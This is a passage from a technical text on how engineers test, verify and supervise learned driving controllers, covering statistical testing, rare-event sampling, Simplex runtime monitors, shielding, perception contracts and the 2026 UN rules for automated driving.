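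Simulators add their own errors. A simulator that models braking only on dry roads will never reproduce a crash caused by a wet road, however many times it is run. Suppose a car passes a million simulated runs, and engineers then repeat 40 of them, chosen at random, on a test track. If the car passes all 40, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the real car fails in at most 7.2% of cases, but the 40 track tests alone would have given the same bound. To get more from the simulator, they have to compare measurements instead of pass/fail results. If the car on the track always stops within 0.3 m of where the simulated car stopped, then the real car is unlikely to crash in a scenario where the simulated car stops with 5 m to spare.

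Engineers can also underestimate a controller's failure rate when they pick it from many versions produced by a search method. Suppose a language model writes 100 programs that each fail 10% of the time, and the engineers test each on 40 random scenarios. Each program has a 1.5% chance of passing all 40, but there is a 77% chance that at least one of the 100 does. The engineers would pick that program and report a failure probability of at most 7.2%, when it is really 10%. They can avoid this by choosing the program first and then testing it on new scenarios, as Wei and colleagues do. If the program fails and the engineers repair it until it passes, those scenarios have become part of the tuning, and the next estimate needs new ones.

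When a controller changes during testing or operation, earlier results may not all apply to the new version. Waymo pools its miles across software releases because dividing them would leave too few for each release. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the effect of the service as a whole, but it could hide a new release that is worse than earlier ones. Waymo uses a separate safety case, not the pooled crash rates, to decide whether a release is safe enough.

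Old recordings are also a poor substitute for new tests because a controller's actions affect the situations it later encounters, as Marzari and colleagues note. A car that brakes earlier than its predecessor will encounter different gaps and speeds from those in the recordings.

Engineers can reuse some simulation results after changing a symbolic controller. When they raise the 40 m threshold to 85 m, the tree's commands change only at gaps between 40 and 85 m. Any simulated run in which the gap stayed outside that range would happen exactly as before, so its result remains valid. The engineers need to repeat only the other runs, from the same starting conditions. Retraining a neural network may slightly change almost every command, so they would have to repeat every run.

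### Searching for failures

Random tests mostly cover easy cases. A search program guided by robustness scores moves towards harder ones. For the car, it might vary the closing speed and the behaviour of the vehicle ahead, and could find the stationary queue within a few dozen runs.

However, if 300 of 1,000 such runs end in a crash, that 30% reflects how well the program searched for crashes, not the car's failure rate. A search that finds no crashes does not justify the 3/*n* bound either, because its runs are not random. Engineers should use search to find faults they can repair, and random tests to estimate how often the remaining faults cause failures.

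Scenario tests, in which engineers list important situations to test, have the same limitation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about crashes that people cause, but the list contains no crashes that only a robotaxi would cause, such as driving into floodwater that a person would have recognised. The results therefore cannot be converted into a death rate.

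Rare-event sampling is meant to find failures as quickly as a search does while also estimating how often they occur. In one version, importance sampling, engineers test hard cases more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. Suppose one approach in 1,000 on the road is to a stationary queue, and engineers use such approaches for 500 of their 1,000 tests. If 50 of the queue tests end in a crash and none of the other tests do, the raw crash rate is 5%. But queues were 500 times as common in the tests as on the road, so each crash counts for only 1/500, and the estimated crash rate on the road is 0.01%, or one approach in 10,000.

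The correction is accurate only if the figure for queues is accurate. If queues actually make up one approach in 200, the failure rate is five times the corrected estimate. The error would not show up in the test results, so the engineers have to get the figure from traffic data.

Another version, known as splitting, breaks a rare failure into more common steps. In a simulator where the car ahead brakes at random, the gap might fall below 10 m in one approach in 100. Engineers save those moments and restart many runs from them, and the gap falls below 5 m in one run in 100. Of the runs restarted from there, one in 100 ends in a collision. Multiplying the three fractions gives an estimate of one crash per million approaches. With 10,000 runs for each step, the method takes 30,000 runs. The same number of ordinary runs would most likely contain no crash.

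Splitting works only if near misses come before the failure. A decision tree might contain one faulty branch that accelerates hard when the gap is between 12.0 and 12.1 m, and runs that skip this range would give no warning. An engineer could find that branch quickly by reading the tree.

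## Adding a runtime monitor and a fallback controller

Proofs, tests and human readers can miss a faulty branch like the one between 12.0 and 12.1 m. Engineers can limit the harm by adding a runtime monitor and a fallback controller to the car's software. The monitor checks the learned controller's commands during the drive, and the fallback controller takes over when a command would be dangerous.

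### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call the standard arrangement of these parts the Simplex architecture. A capable main controller runs the machine almost all the time, and nobody has to prove it safe. The fallback is a simple controller with one task, such as stopping. At every step, the monitor selects which of the two is in control. In Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground, the fallback is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes.

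The monitor's decision depends on the recoverable region, the set of all states from which the fallback can keep the machine safe indefinitely. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), this region has to allow for the machine's inertia. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 5 m from a stationary queue, has not hit anything yet, but no fallback can prevent a collision. Engineers can compute the region with reachable sets or a barrier certificate.

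For the four-rule car, suppose the fallback brakes at 6 m/s² until the gap stops shrinking. If the car ahead holds its speed and the brakes respond at once, the gap shrinks by *v*²/12 metres, where *v* is the initial closing speed in m/s. The recoverable region therefore contains every state with a gap of at least *v*²/12 metres, which is 18.75 m at a closing speed of 15 m/s.

If the monitor waited until the car had left this region, the fallback would start too late. It therefore has to work out where the main controller's command would put the car at the next check, and switch now if that state lies outside the region. Let the time between checks be *T*, and let the command change the closing speed at a rate *a*, which is negative for braking. By the next check, the gap has shrunk by *vT* + *aT*²/2 and the closing speed is *v* + *aT*. The monitor accepts the command only if

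gap − (vT + aT²/2) ≥ (v + aT)²/12.

With a check every 0.1 s and a closing speed of 15 m/s, this gives a different limit for each command:

| Command | Smallest gap at which the monitor accepts it |
|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 20.8 m |
| Hold speed | 20.3 m |
| Brake gently at 2 m/s² | 19.7 m |
| Brake hard at 6 m/s² | 18.8 m |

A simpler monitor ignores the command and always assumes the worst one, so it would switch at 20.8 m in every case.

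This monitor prevents the crash into the stationary queue. The car reaches the 40 m mark at 20 m/s and the tree brakes gently, as before. When the gap is between 30 and 32 m, the monitor calculates that another step of gentle braking would take the car out of the recoverable region. The fallback then stops the car just short of the queue, so it no longer hits the last vehicle at 12.6 m/s. At a closing speed of 15 m/s, the monitor never intervenes because the tree brakes hard in time.

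The engineer also has to decide when the main controller gets control back. If the monitor returned it as soon as the car was inside the region, the tree could immediately drive the car back to the edge, and the two controllers would keep alternating. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) prevents this by keeping the fallback in control for a minimum time. For the car, braking until the gap stops shrinking has the same effect.

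### Switching too late

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tested a Simplex system on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its planned path. The fallback was a standard path-following formula with a slower and a faster version. The researchers injected faults into the main controller, and in simulation they did this by reversing its steering.

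In simulations using the same equations that defined the recoverable region, looking one step (0.05 s) ahead was enough to keep the robot within 0.98 m of the path in all 4,000 runs. With the same setting, the real robot strayed by up to 11.4 m. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays, so the robot was often beyond recovery when the monitor switched to the fallback controller.

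Looking more steps ahead made up for this. With ten steps, the real robot left its 1 m corridor three times in 129 interventions. With 15 steps, it never strayed by more than 0.68 m in 70 interventions. But 15 was chosen by trial and error, so the evidence that the real robot stays in its corridor comes from those 70 interventions, not from the proof.

The car has the same weakness. If its brakes take 0.2 s to respond and the fallback starts at the edge of the region, the car travels 3 m before it begins to slow, and it hits the vehicle ahead at 6 m/s. The engineer has to measure this delay and add it to *T*.

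### Shielding

A shield blocks individual unsafe commands and otherwise leaves the main controller in charge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the idea to a 2018 paper by Alshiekh and colleagues. At a gap of 20 m and a closing speed of 15 m/s, a shield based on the table above would remove "accelerate" and "hold speed" and leave the two braking commands. A neural network usually gives every command a score, so the shield can pick the highest-scoring command that remains. A decision tree normally gives only one command, so the engineer has to add a rule for replacing a blocked command, such as taking the mildest command the shield allows. If the controller is a formula, the shield can lower the formula's output to the highest safe acceleration.

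When an action's outcome is partly random, the shield needs a limit on risk. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the risk of every action in every state and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 1% or 0.1%. This works only if the software can list every state, as in a small grid world. Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated shielding mainly in small environments with discrete states.

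A formula can describe the recoverable region without listing every state. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) used such a formula to protect a neural network trained to drive in a highway simulator. During training, the cars ahead had rarely braked hard. In 1,000 test drives in which the car ahead made an emergency stop, the network crashed 996 times, although every drive started in a recoverable state. With a shield, it never crashed. A monitor that replaced every unsafe command with braking also prevented all the crashes and earned the same average reward, so the shield's extra freedom brought no measurable benefit in this test.

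A shield can also run during training. The controller may then not learn to avoid danger on its own, so engineers should not remove the shield later without new tests.

### Checking the model during the drive

Prebet and colleagues derived their formula from a proof they made with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The proof shows that a car never hits the one ahead, however long the trip, if its acceleration obeys certain conditions. It allows for reaction time and for the car ahead braking as hard as it can. The ModelPlex method then turns such a proof into a runtime monitor by deriving a formula that relates the values before a step to the values after it. As long as the measured values satisfy this formula, the proof applies to the real system.

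ModelPlex can check both the controller and its surroundings. It tests whether the controller's command lies in the range that the proof allows, and whether the car moved as the equations predict. Suppose the equations assume that hard braking always gives a deceleration of at least 6 m/s². Then 0.1 s of hard braking should reduce the closing speed by at least 0.6 m/s. On the wet road the closing speed falls by only 0.3 m/s, so the surroundings check fails after one step.

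For that approach, the warning comes too late. A car closing at 15 m/s has about 19 m left when the fallback starts, but it needs 37.5 m on the wet road. Earlier gentle braking would not have revealed the problem, because a wet road still allows braking at 2 m/s². The car therefore also needs a way to detect rain before it has to brake hard.

Prebet and colleagues had to relax the check on the surroundings because their simulator departed from the equations so often that the full check would have switched the shield off in most situations. They checked only whether the car was still in the recoverable region. Their crash figures are therefore evidence only for the check on commands.

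In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) built a monitor of this type by hand for Autoware, an open-source driving system. The proof concerns reaching the next point on a planned route within a set tolerance for position and speed. Ishii recorded simulated drives on a map of Tokyo, divided them into thousands of short segments and checked each one afterwards. Every segment that met all the monitor's conditions reached its target.

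The tolerance determined how useful the alarms were. With tolerances of 0.2 m for position and 0.8 m/s for speed, 6.8% of segments in the simpler of two simulators started correctly but then broke a condition. Most of these segments missed their target, and about one alarm in six was false. With a speed tolerance of 3.2 m/s, three in four alarms were false. The monitor never intervened in a drive, so the study does not show whether its warnings come early enough to help.

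### A symbolic controller in either role

If a learned tree is the main controller, the safety claim depends mostly on the monitor and the fallback. The evidence about the tree can then be statistical, based on how often the monitor has to intervene in random tests. The tree's readability still helps, because engineers can work out in advance where the monitor will intervene, as with the queue, and change the threshold that causes it.

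A fallback needs stronger evidence because it has to work from every state in the recoverable region. It needs a proof that it does, a check that the code matches the proof, and a measured response time. Small trees and short formulas suit this role because software can often verify them. Jäger and colleagues chose a simple formula for this reason and simplified it further, but verification still took about 100 minutes for each version.

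A controller that performs well in normal driving can be a poor fallback. At 40 m and 20 m/s, the four-rule tree crashes the car, while its "brake hard" command alone would stop it within 33.3 m. The engineer should therefore use only that command as the fallback.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks the fallback controller's planned commands during operation instead of requiring a proof of the fallback. In simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, the system prevented collisions even though the neural controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. A tree that is too large to verify in advance could serve as a fallback this way, but the safety case would need evidence that the checking program is correct and always finishes in time.

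In either role, the monitor and the fallback must keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller. If the main controller, monitor and fallback share a computer and it freezes, none of them can apply the brakes.

### A checker that may be perfect

The failure rates of a main controller and its backup usually cannot be multiplied to get the failure rate of the whole system, because some situations are difficult for both. Suppose the main controller fails on 1 demand in 10,000, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act to prevent an accident, and the backup fails on 1 demand in 100. Multiplying these figures gives 1 failure in a million demands. But if the backup fails in every situation in which the main controller fails, the system still fails on 1 demand in 10,000.

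Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplying is correct. They consider a backup so simple that it may be perfect, meaning it will never fail. They ask how likely the backup is to contain any fault, rather than how often it fails.

Let *p*_A be the probability that the main controller fails on a demand and *p*_B the probability that the checker is imperfect. If the main controller works or the checker is perfect, there is no accident. This leaves only the case in which the main controller fails and the checker is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the worst assumption, that an imperfect checker fails every time the main controller does. Whether the checker contains a fault is a fixed fact about it, which does not change from one demand to the next and reveals nothing about whether the main controller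 will fail on this one. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

P(accident on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B = 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

This reduces the number of tests needed. By the 3/*n* rule, directly showing a rate of 1 in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure, while showing a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

However, the bound averages over the assessor's uncertainty about whether the checker is perfect. If 100,000 cars with the same software each meet 100 demands a day, the bound is an average of ten accidents a day. That average combines a 99% chance that the checker is perfect and there are no accidents with a 1% chance that there are up to 1,000 a day. A regulator may care more about that 1% chance than about the average.

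The result also has conditions:

- In the car, the "checker" has to include both the monitor and the fallback, because a correct alarm followed by a braking failure is still a crash.
- Perfection means never allowing the accident. A proof that the code matches its specification supports this only if the specification is right.
- One failure of the checker in final testing ends the claim, and the engineers have to replace it.
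- The assessor's doubts about the two parts must be independent, so the parts must not share a cause of failure.

Littlewood and Rushby account for shared causes by adding a term *C*, the probability of a fault that defeats both parts. The bound becomes *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*_A × *p*_B. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for *C*, which raises the bound in the example from 1 in a million to about 11 in a million. Almost all the risk then comes from shared faults, so a better proof of the checker would hardly reduce it.

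A shared radar is one such cause. If it overstates every gap by 3 m, both the tree and the monitor react 3 m late. The car approaching the queue at 20 m/s then hits it at about 5 to 6 m/s, even though the monitor and fallback work as designed. Giving the monitor its own sensor, preferably of a different type, reduces this risk.

A second sensor does not help if the requirement is wrong. The monitor for the four-rule car assumes that the vehicle ahead holds its speed. In the earlier example, two cars are driving at 20 m/s, 15 m apart, when the one ahead brakes at 8 m/s². The monitor does not intervene before the tree brakes hard by itself, and the car still crashes at about 10 m/s. The remedy is to base the recoverable region on the safe following distance, which allows for braking by the vehicle ahead.

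### Needless interventions

An intervention at the wrong moment can itself cause an accident. If a false radar reading makes the fallback brake hard on an empty road, the truck behind may hit the car. A missed alarm matters only when the main controller fails, but a false alarm can occur at any check. At ten checks a second, or 36,000 an hour, one false alarm per million checks would cause needless emergency braking about once every 28 hours of driving. Littlewood and Rushby therefore ask for much stronger evidence against false alarms, up to a 1 in a million chance of imperfection, when a needless intervention is dangerous.

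In May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903 stalled several times and rolled violently. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as faulty data and triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. The roll rates were real, and the monitor had done what its requirement specified.

Suppressing false alarms can be just as dangerous. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate computer monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system discarded its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which could have revealed the problem much earlier and seems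 unlikely to cause false alarms.

A gentler fallback would reduce the risk of the car being hit from behind. If it braked at 3 m/s² instead of 6 m/s² when closing at 15 m/s, it would have to start at 37.5 m instead of 18.75 m, so it would intervene more often but less abruptly. Some machines have no harmless fallback. A walking robot may fall over if it stops mid-stride, and operators cannot simply switch off a power grid.

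### A fallback that rarely runs

A better main controller triggers the fallback less often, so operation provides less evidence of how well the fallback works. Jäger and colleagues also drove their robot three times around an urban course with a neural network as the main controller. Apart from activations at the start and end, the fallback intervened three times, and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path. By the calculation from the previous section, three interventions without a failure rule out only failure rates above 63%. The 70 successful interventions on the circular test tracks lower that bound to about 4%, but those tests used injected faults and a 15-step look-ahead, whereas the urban drives used 12 steps.

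Engineers therefore have to trigger the fallback deliberately, at different speeds, on wet and dry roads and with the vehicle fully loaded. They also have to test it with many vehicles at once. When Waymo cars sent requests to remote staff at dark traffic signals, the requests became a hazard only when hundreds of cars sent them together. After release, a short full-force braking test in an empty yard each morning would reveal worn brakes before the fallback has to use them.

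## Perception and traffic in road vehicles

The monitor and the fallback controller use the same kind of input as the tree they protect. In a road car, a neural network often produces that input from camera images. A proof about the rule "brake if there is a pedestrian ahead" covers only pedestrians the network detects, so the car can follow the rule and still hit someone the network missed. In traffic, a proof also depends on assumptions about what other drivers will do.

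### Perception contracts

Nobody can define a pedestrian or a lane in terms of pixels, so nobody can prove that a network recognises every one. Engineers can instead write a perception contract, which requires the network's estimate to lie within a stated distance of the true value whenever the car is in a certain range of states and conditions. The safety argument combines a proof that the car is safe if the contract holds with tests of how often the network meets it.

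The controller determines how strict the contract must be. Suppose the four-rule car overstates every gap by *e* metres, so both stages of braking start *e* metres late. Gentle braking still reduces the square of the closing speed *v* by 120. Hard braking then needs (*v*² − 120)/12 metres, but only 10 − *e* metres remain. The car therefore stops in time if *e* is at most 20 − *v*²/12.

| Closing speed when gentle braking starts | Largest safe error in the gap |
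|---|---|
| 12 m/s | 8 m |
| 14 m/s | 3.7 m |
| 15 m/s | 1.25 m |
| 15.5 m/s | Practically none |

A single limit of 1.25 m would be simpler to write down, but at 12 m/s it is more than six times as strict as necessary.

A contract also has to cover objects that the network misses. Suppose the car takes an image every 0.1 s and repeats its last command when the network misses the vehicle ahead. After closing at 15 m/s from 40 m, the car can still avoid a collision if the network misses the vehicle once at the 10 m mark, but two misses in a row delay hard braking by 0.2 s and cause a crash. If the network misses the vehicle in 1% of images at random, the car crashes once in 10,000 approaches. But images taken 0.1 s apart are nearly identical, and glare that hides the vehicle ahead in one will probably hide it in the next. If half of all misses continue into the next image, the car crashes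 once in 200 approaches. Accuracy on single images is the same in both cases, so the contract has to limit how long a miss can last.

### Deriving a contract from the controller

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, compute contracts of this type automatically and call them safe abstractions. Their main example is a simulated electric car that has to stay in its lane. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in each camera image, and further software turns them into two numbers, the car's distance *d* from the lane centre and the angle *ψ* between the car and the lane. A short formula written by engineers, the Stanley controller, then sets the steering angle:

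δ = ψ + arctan(K·d / v)

Here *v* is the car's speed and *K* sets how sharply the car steers back to the centre. The formula applies up to the largest angle the wheels can turn.

The method replaces the network with a simple description of what it may output:

1. Divide the car's possible states, up to 1.2 m from the lane centre and 15 degrees off its direction, into as many as 160 cells.
2. For each cell, compare the network's estimates with the true values in at least 300 simulated images, and fit a linear formula that describes the network's usual bias there.
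3. Let a solver find the smallest departure from this formula that would make the car's tracking error grow in the next step. The tracking error is the size of the steering angle that the Stanley formula gives for the true values. Any smaller departure is safe, so this distance becomes the cell's limit.
4. Use CBMC, a program that checks C code, to confirm that the control code never lets the tracking error grow while the estimates stay within these limits.

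The limits are derived from the safety requirement rather than from the network's measured errors, so the proof is bound to succeed. Experiments must then measure how often the real network stays within the limits. With the finest division, it did so for more than 90% of images in several cells, but it rarely did near the lane centre. A car that is exactly centred and aligned has a tracking error of zero, so any wrong estimate makes the error grow, and the limit shrinks to zero. Hsieh and colleagues argue that this matters little because the car is already where it should be. The network also often exceeded the limits for cars well away from the centre that were already heading back at the right angle. Their tracking error is zero too, and the requirement that it never grow in a single step is too strict for them.

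Even at a 90% match rate, one estimate in ten falls outside the range that the proof covers. If these failures were independent, the chance that 50 images in a row all met the contract would be 0.5%. One bad estimate seldom takes a car out of its lane, because the next good one corrects it, but a proof that assumes every estimate meets the contract does not cover a drive with a bad estimate. Hsieh and colleagues also warn against treating the match rate as a probability of safety, because they sampled positions and road types evenly, whereas a car encounters some more often than others.

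Hsieh and colleagues tested on two-lane, four-lane and six-lane roads by day and at dawn, and the match rates improved when they kept only the two-lane road. An engineer could use these rates to set the operating domain, restricting the car to roads where the match is high, or could collect more training images for the cells where it is low.

A second example, a simulated farm robot that drives between rows of maize or tobacco, gave similar results. The robot must neither touch the plants nor turn more than 30 degrees away from the row, but the printed formula mistakenly counts a state as unsafe only if both happen together. A robot that hit the plants while turned less than 30 degrees would therefore count as safe. The proofs rely on the tracking error instead, so the mistake probably does not affect them.

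### Reasoning shortcuts

A contract on the gap limits the size of an error, but a symbol such as "pedestrian" can also be wrong because the network has learned to use it for something else. This can happen when engineers train a recognition network together with fixed rules and label the images only with the correct action. The network then learns whatever symbols make the rules produce that action. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

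Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. An image can contain neither, only a pedestrian, only a red light, or both. In the first case the network must report neither, or the car would stop for no reason. In each of the other three it can report a pedestrian, a red light or both, since any of these makes the car stop. There are therefore 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to map the images to symbols so that the car always acts correctly, but only one gives both symbols their proper meaning. In another, the network labels every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian.

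The mistake becomes dangerous when a different rule uses the same symbols. An ambulance on an emergency call may pass a red light but must still stop for pedestrians. If the symbols for red lights and pedestrians are swapped, the ambulance stops at red lights and does not stop for pedestrians. A reviewer will not find the error by reading the ambulance's rule, because the rule is correct as written.

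Researchers can find such mistakes with BDD-OIA, a benchmark of dashcam images that people labelled with both the possible actions, such as moving forward or stopping, and the reasons for them. They can train a system on the actions alone and then check whether it recognises the reasons. Marconato and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that systems could choose actions well while recognising the reasons poorly. Richards and colleagues found shortcuts that followed the same pattern in their hybrid systems.

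Training on several rules at once removes many shortcuts. If the network must produce the right action for both the ordinary car and the ambulance, only 4 of the 27 possibilities remain. They differ in whether the network reports a red light when a pedestrian is also present, which affects neither rule. A third rule might depend on that difference, so the engineers also need some images labeled with the symbols themselves, and the safety case should report how accurately the network identifies each symbol.

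### Drivers who react

A car that changes lanes in front of a faster driver relies on that driver to brake. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, the driver behind is travelling at 25 m/s, and traffic ahead prevents the car from going faster. The gap between them shrinks at 5 m/s until the driver reacts. If the driver takes *t* seconds to react and then brakes at *b* m/s², the car needs a gap of at least 5*t* + 25/(2*b*) metres to avoid a collision.

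| Assumption about the driver behind | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Brakes at 4 m/s² after 0.5 s | 5.6 m |
| Brakes at 2 m/s² after 1 s | 11.3 m |
| Brakes at 2 m/s² after 2 s | 16.3 m |
| Does not brake | No gap is enough |

A proof can be correct under the assumption in any of the first three rows. The last row, the only one without a helpful assumption, rules out changing lanes in dense traffic, so an engineer who wants the car to do this has to choose one of the first three assumptions and support it with measurements of real drivers.

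Measurements of how drivers respond to lane changes can become outdated because driverless cars change that behaviour. If drivers find out that driverless cars always give way, some will accelerate to close the gap. Recordings made before the cars arrived cannot show this. The operator therefore has to keep measuring how drivers respond, and the car needs a plan for when the driver behind does not slow down, such as returning to its own lane while it still can.

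Two cars with the same controller can also violate the assumptions each makes about the other. If both arrive at a junction at the same time and follow the rule "wait while another car is waiting", each provably never pulls out in front of a waiting car, but both wait indefinitely. If the rule is "go if the other car is waiting", both go at once. Giving way to the car on the right solves the problem for two cars on crossing roads, but if four cars arrive from four sides, each has one on its right and all four wait.

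### Traffic law and its exceptions

People solve the four-car problem by waving or edging forward. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) describes driving as subject to local custom and to "standards of reasonableness or implicit negotiation between vehicle operators". Some legal duties, such as obeying default speed limits and moving over for emergency workers, are not posted on signs. When a law depends on what is reasonable, a court may have to decide what it required.

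*Framing Rules of the Road Compliance for Driving Automation Systems* (2026) argues that engineers must convert the relevant laws into explicit logic, since an automated system lacks the experience and social norms that human drivers use to fill gaps in those laws. Rule sets and programs suit this task better than neural networks because an engineer can compare each rule with the law it implements and have the car switch rules when it crosses a state border.

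Exceptions to traffic rules make a controller's logic longer, and each one usually adds another symbol that can be wrong. For example, a car that never crosses a solid centre line will stay stuck behind a broken-down van. If the engineer adds an exception for stationary obstacles when the oncoming lane is clear, the car will also overtake a van that is only waiting at a traffic light. The exception therefore needs a symbol for "broken down", which a network has to recognise from hazard lights, an open bonnet or the absence of a queue. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, and a learning algorithm's data may contain no examples of most of them.

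A proof that the car never crosses the line would succeed for the first version, but that version is useless behind the van. For the later versions, the proof depends on a perception contract for "broken down", which is much harder to test than a contract for a distance.

### Learned symbolic drivers so far

Learned symbolic controllers have handled only small parts of driving. The 2018 racing programs drove on a simulated track with no traffic laws. In 2021, Schmidt and colleagues trained a neural driver by reinforcement learning with safety distances built in, then extracted a decision tree from it. The tree was safer than the network, and they proved that it avoided every catastrophic event in a simplified, linear model of how the vehicles move.

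Inductive logic programming starts from labelled examples and facts about each, and searches for short rules that cover all the examples of one kind and none of the other. Suppose a move into the left lane was safe when the lane was empty and when the nearest car was 50 m behind, but unsafe with a car alongside and with one 8 m behind. The program might learn "unsafe if a car in the left lane is less than 10 m away". This rule fits all four examples, but it allows the move when a car 30 m behind is approaching at 15 m/s and would arrive in two seconds. Because the rule is readable, a reviewer can notice that it leaves out speed and add an example to correct it.

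Researchers have used this method to learn driving rules from synthetic examples. They compared the rules with neural networks trained to imitate drivers, using HighD and NGSim, two collections of recorded traffic from German and American highways. The rules performed well on collision rate, lane changes and average speed. But the recorded cars cannot react to the car being controlled, and the lane-change table shows how much can depend on whether they do.

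More recently, the shield by Prebet and colleagues and Ishii's monitor for Autoware used symbolic logic to supervise a driving system rather than to drive, and both worked in simulators. None of these projects put a learned symbolic controller in charge of a car on a public road, so a manufacturer seeking approval for one could not cite their results as road experience.

### The UN rules

The global rules adopted on 24 June 2026 consist of two texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries that write the requirements into their own law, such as the United States. According to a United Nations notice (2026), member countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had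 expected it to take effect about a month after the vote.

Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles. Japan's representative explained that the two texts rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass marks, as UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records. UNECE is the UN commission that hosts the vehicle forum. A manufacturer has four main duties:

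- run a safety management system for the whole life of the driving system, and have it audited;
- test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that the simulator is credible;
- submit a safety case that covers the entire driving task;
- monitor the vehicles after release, record safety-relevant data and report on their performance.

A proof that a tree keeps a safe distance would be useful evidence for the safety case, but the "entire driving task" also includes recognising the vehicle ahead, changing lanes and obeying traffic law.

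The general standard is the performance of a competent and careful human driver. The January draft also said the system's driving "shall not cause collisions" and must comply with traffic rules. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers and suppliers in the United States, objected that no vehicle can guarantee this when sensors are obscured and other people behave unpredictably. The word "cause" weakens the objection, because a car hit from behind at a red light has not caused the collision. But someone still has to decide who caused a crash after a lane change in which one driver expected the other to brake. The draft acknowledges that causes are complicated.

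Manufacturers also have some freedom in defining the careful human driver. A proposed change to the official guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let them compare the system with either crash data or a model of good driving behaviour, as long as they explain their choice. The proposal does not rank these approaches. For the four-rule car, a comparison with crash data would need many miles of driving, while a behavioural model could show by analysis that a careful driver would have braked earlier for the stationary queue.

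In-service monitoring can track warning signs as well as crashes. The European Commission tested two such signs on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a dataset of ordinary American drivers. According to the results listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the gap to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. An operator could learn something about a car-following controller from the gaps it keeps, long before there are enough crashes to count. The scores could differ for driverless cars, because these results come from human drivers.

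Britain has listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that lack matching assessment instructions. A new workshop on putting the rules into practice first met in October 2026.

### China and the United States

China's rules followed in August 2026. According to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), China's representative had told the UN working party in January that the national regulation builds on the draft global text and adds more detailed provisions. A manufacturer with a safety case for the UN rules should therefore find much of China's approach familiar, but may need to add to its documents.

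In the United States, by contrast, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the law requires federal safety standards to be objective and measurable. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adoption of the global text but argued that its rules on safety cases and management systems regulate a company's internal processes instead of the vehicle's performance. These rules do conflict with the requirement for objective standards, because two competent assessors may disagree about whether a safety case is convincing, whereas a braking test gives the same result whoever performs it. However, no fixed set of tests could have covered the dark traffic lights and flooded roads that caused trouble for Waymo, and rules on safety cases can at least require the company to look for such situations.

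According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), countries that take part in the global agreement are expected to start adopting some or all of the text into national law, and to give written reasons if they cannot. So far, American work on automated driving has been largely preparatory. NHTSA has studied how 81 existing vehicle standards apply to new designs, including automated vehicles, and asked for comments on the results in *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025). In July 2026 it began to update its voluntary guidance. The proposed chapters include safety cases, remote assistance and work zones, and the comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

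### Whether a readable controller counts for more

An expert comment in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) describes the UN rules as technology neutral, so a decision tree has to meet the same requirements as a neural network. Neither the Chinese representative's remarks nor the list of chapters for the American guidance mentions a separate category for readable controllers. A readable controller can still make the required evidence cheaper for the manufacturer to produce.

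This may change. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN group examine end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions. Japan was concerned that people have little insight into the decisions, that results are hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident. The group would first identify the problems, then discuss possible special requirements, and finally consider amendments. Extra requirements for end-to-end systems would indirectly favour readable controllers. The Netherlands has instead suggested that regulators check how a company manages its AI development and avoid AI tests for individual products, in which case the form of the controller would not matter.

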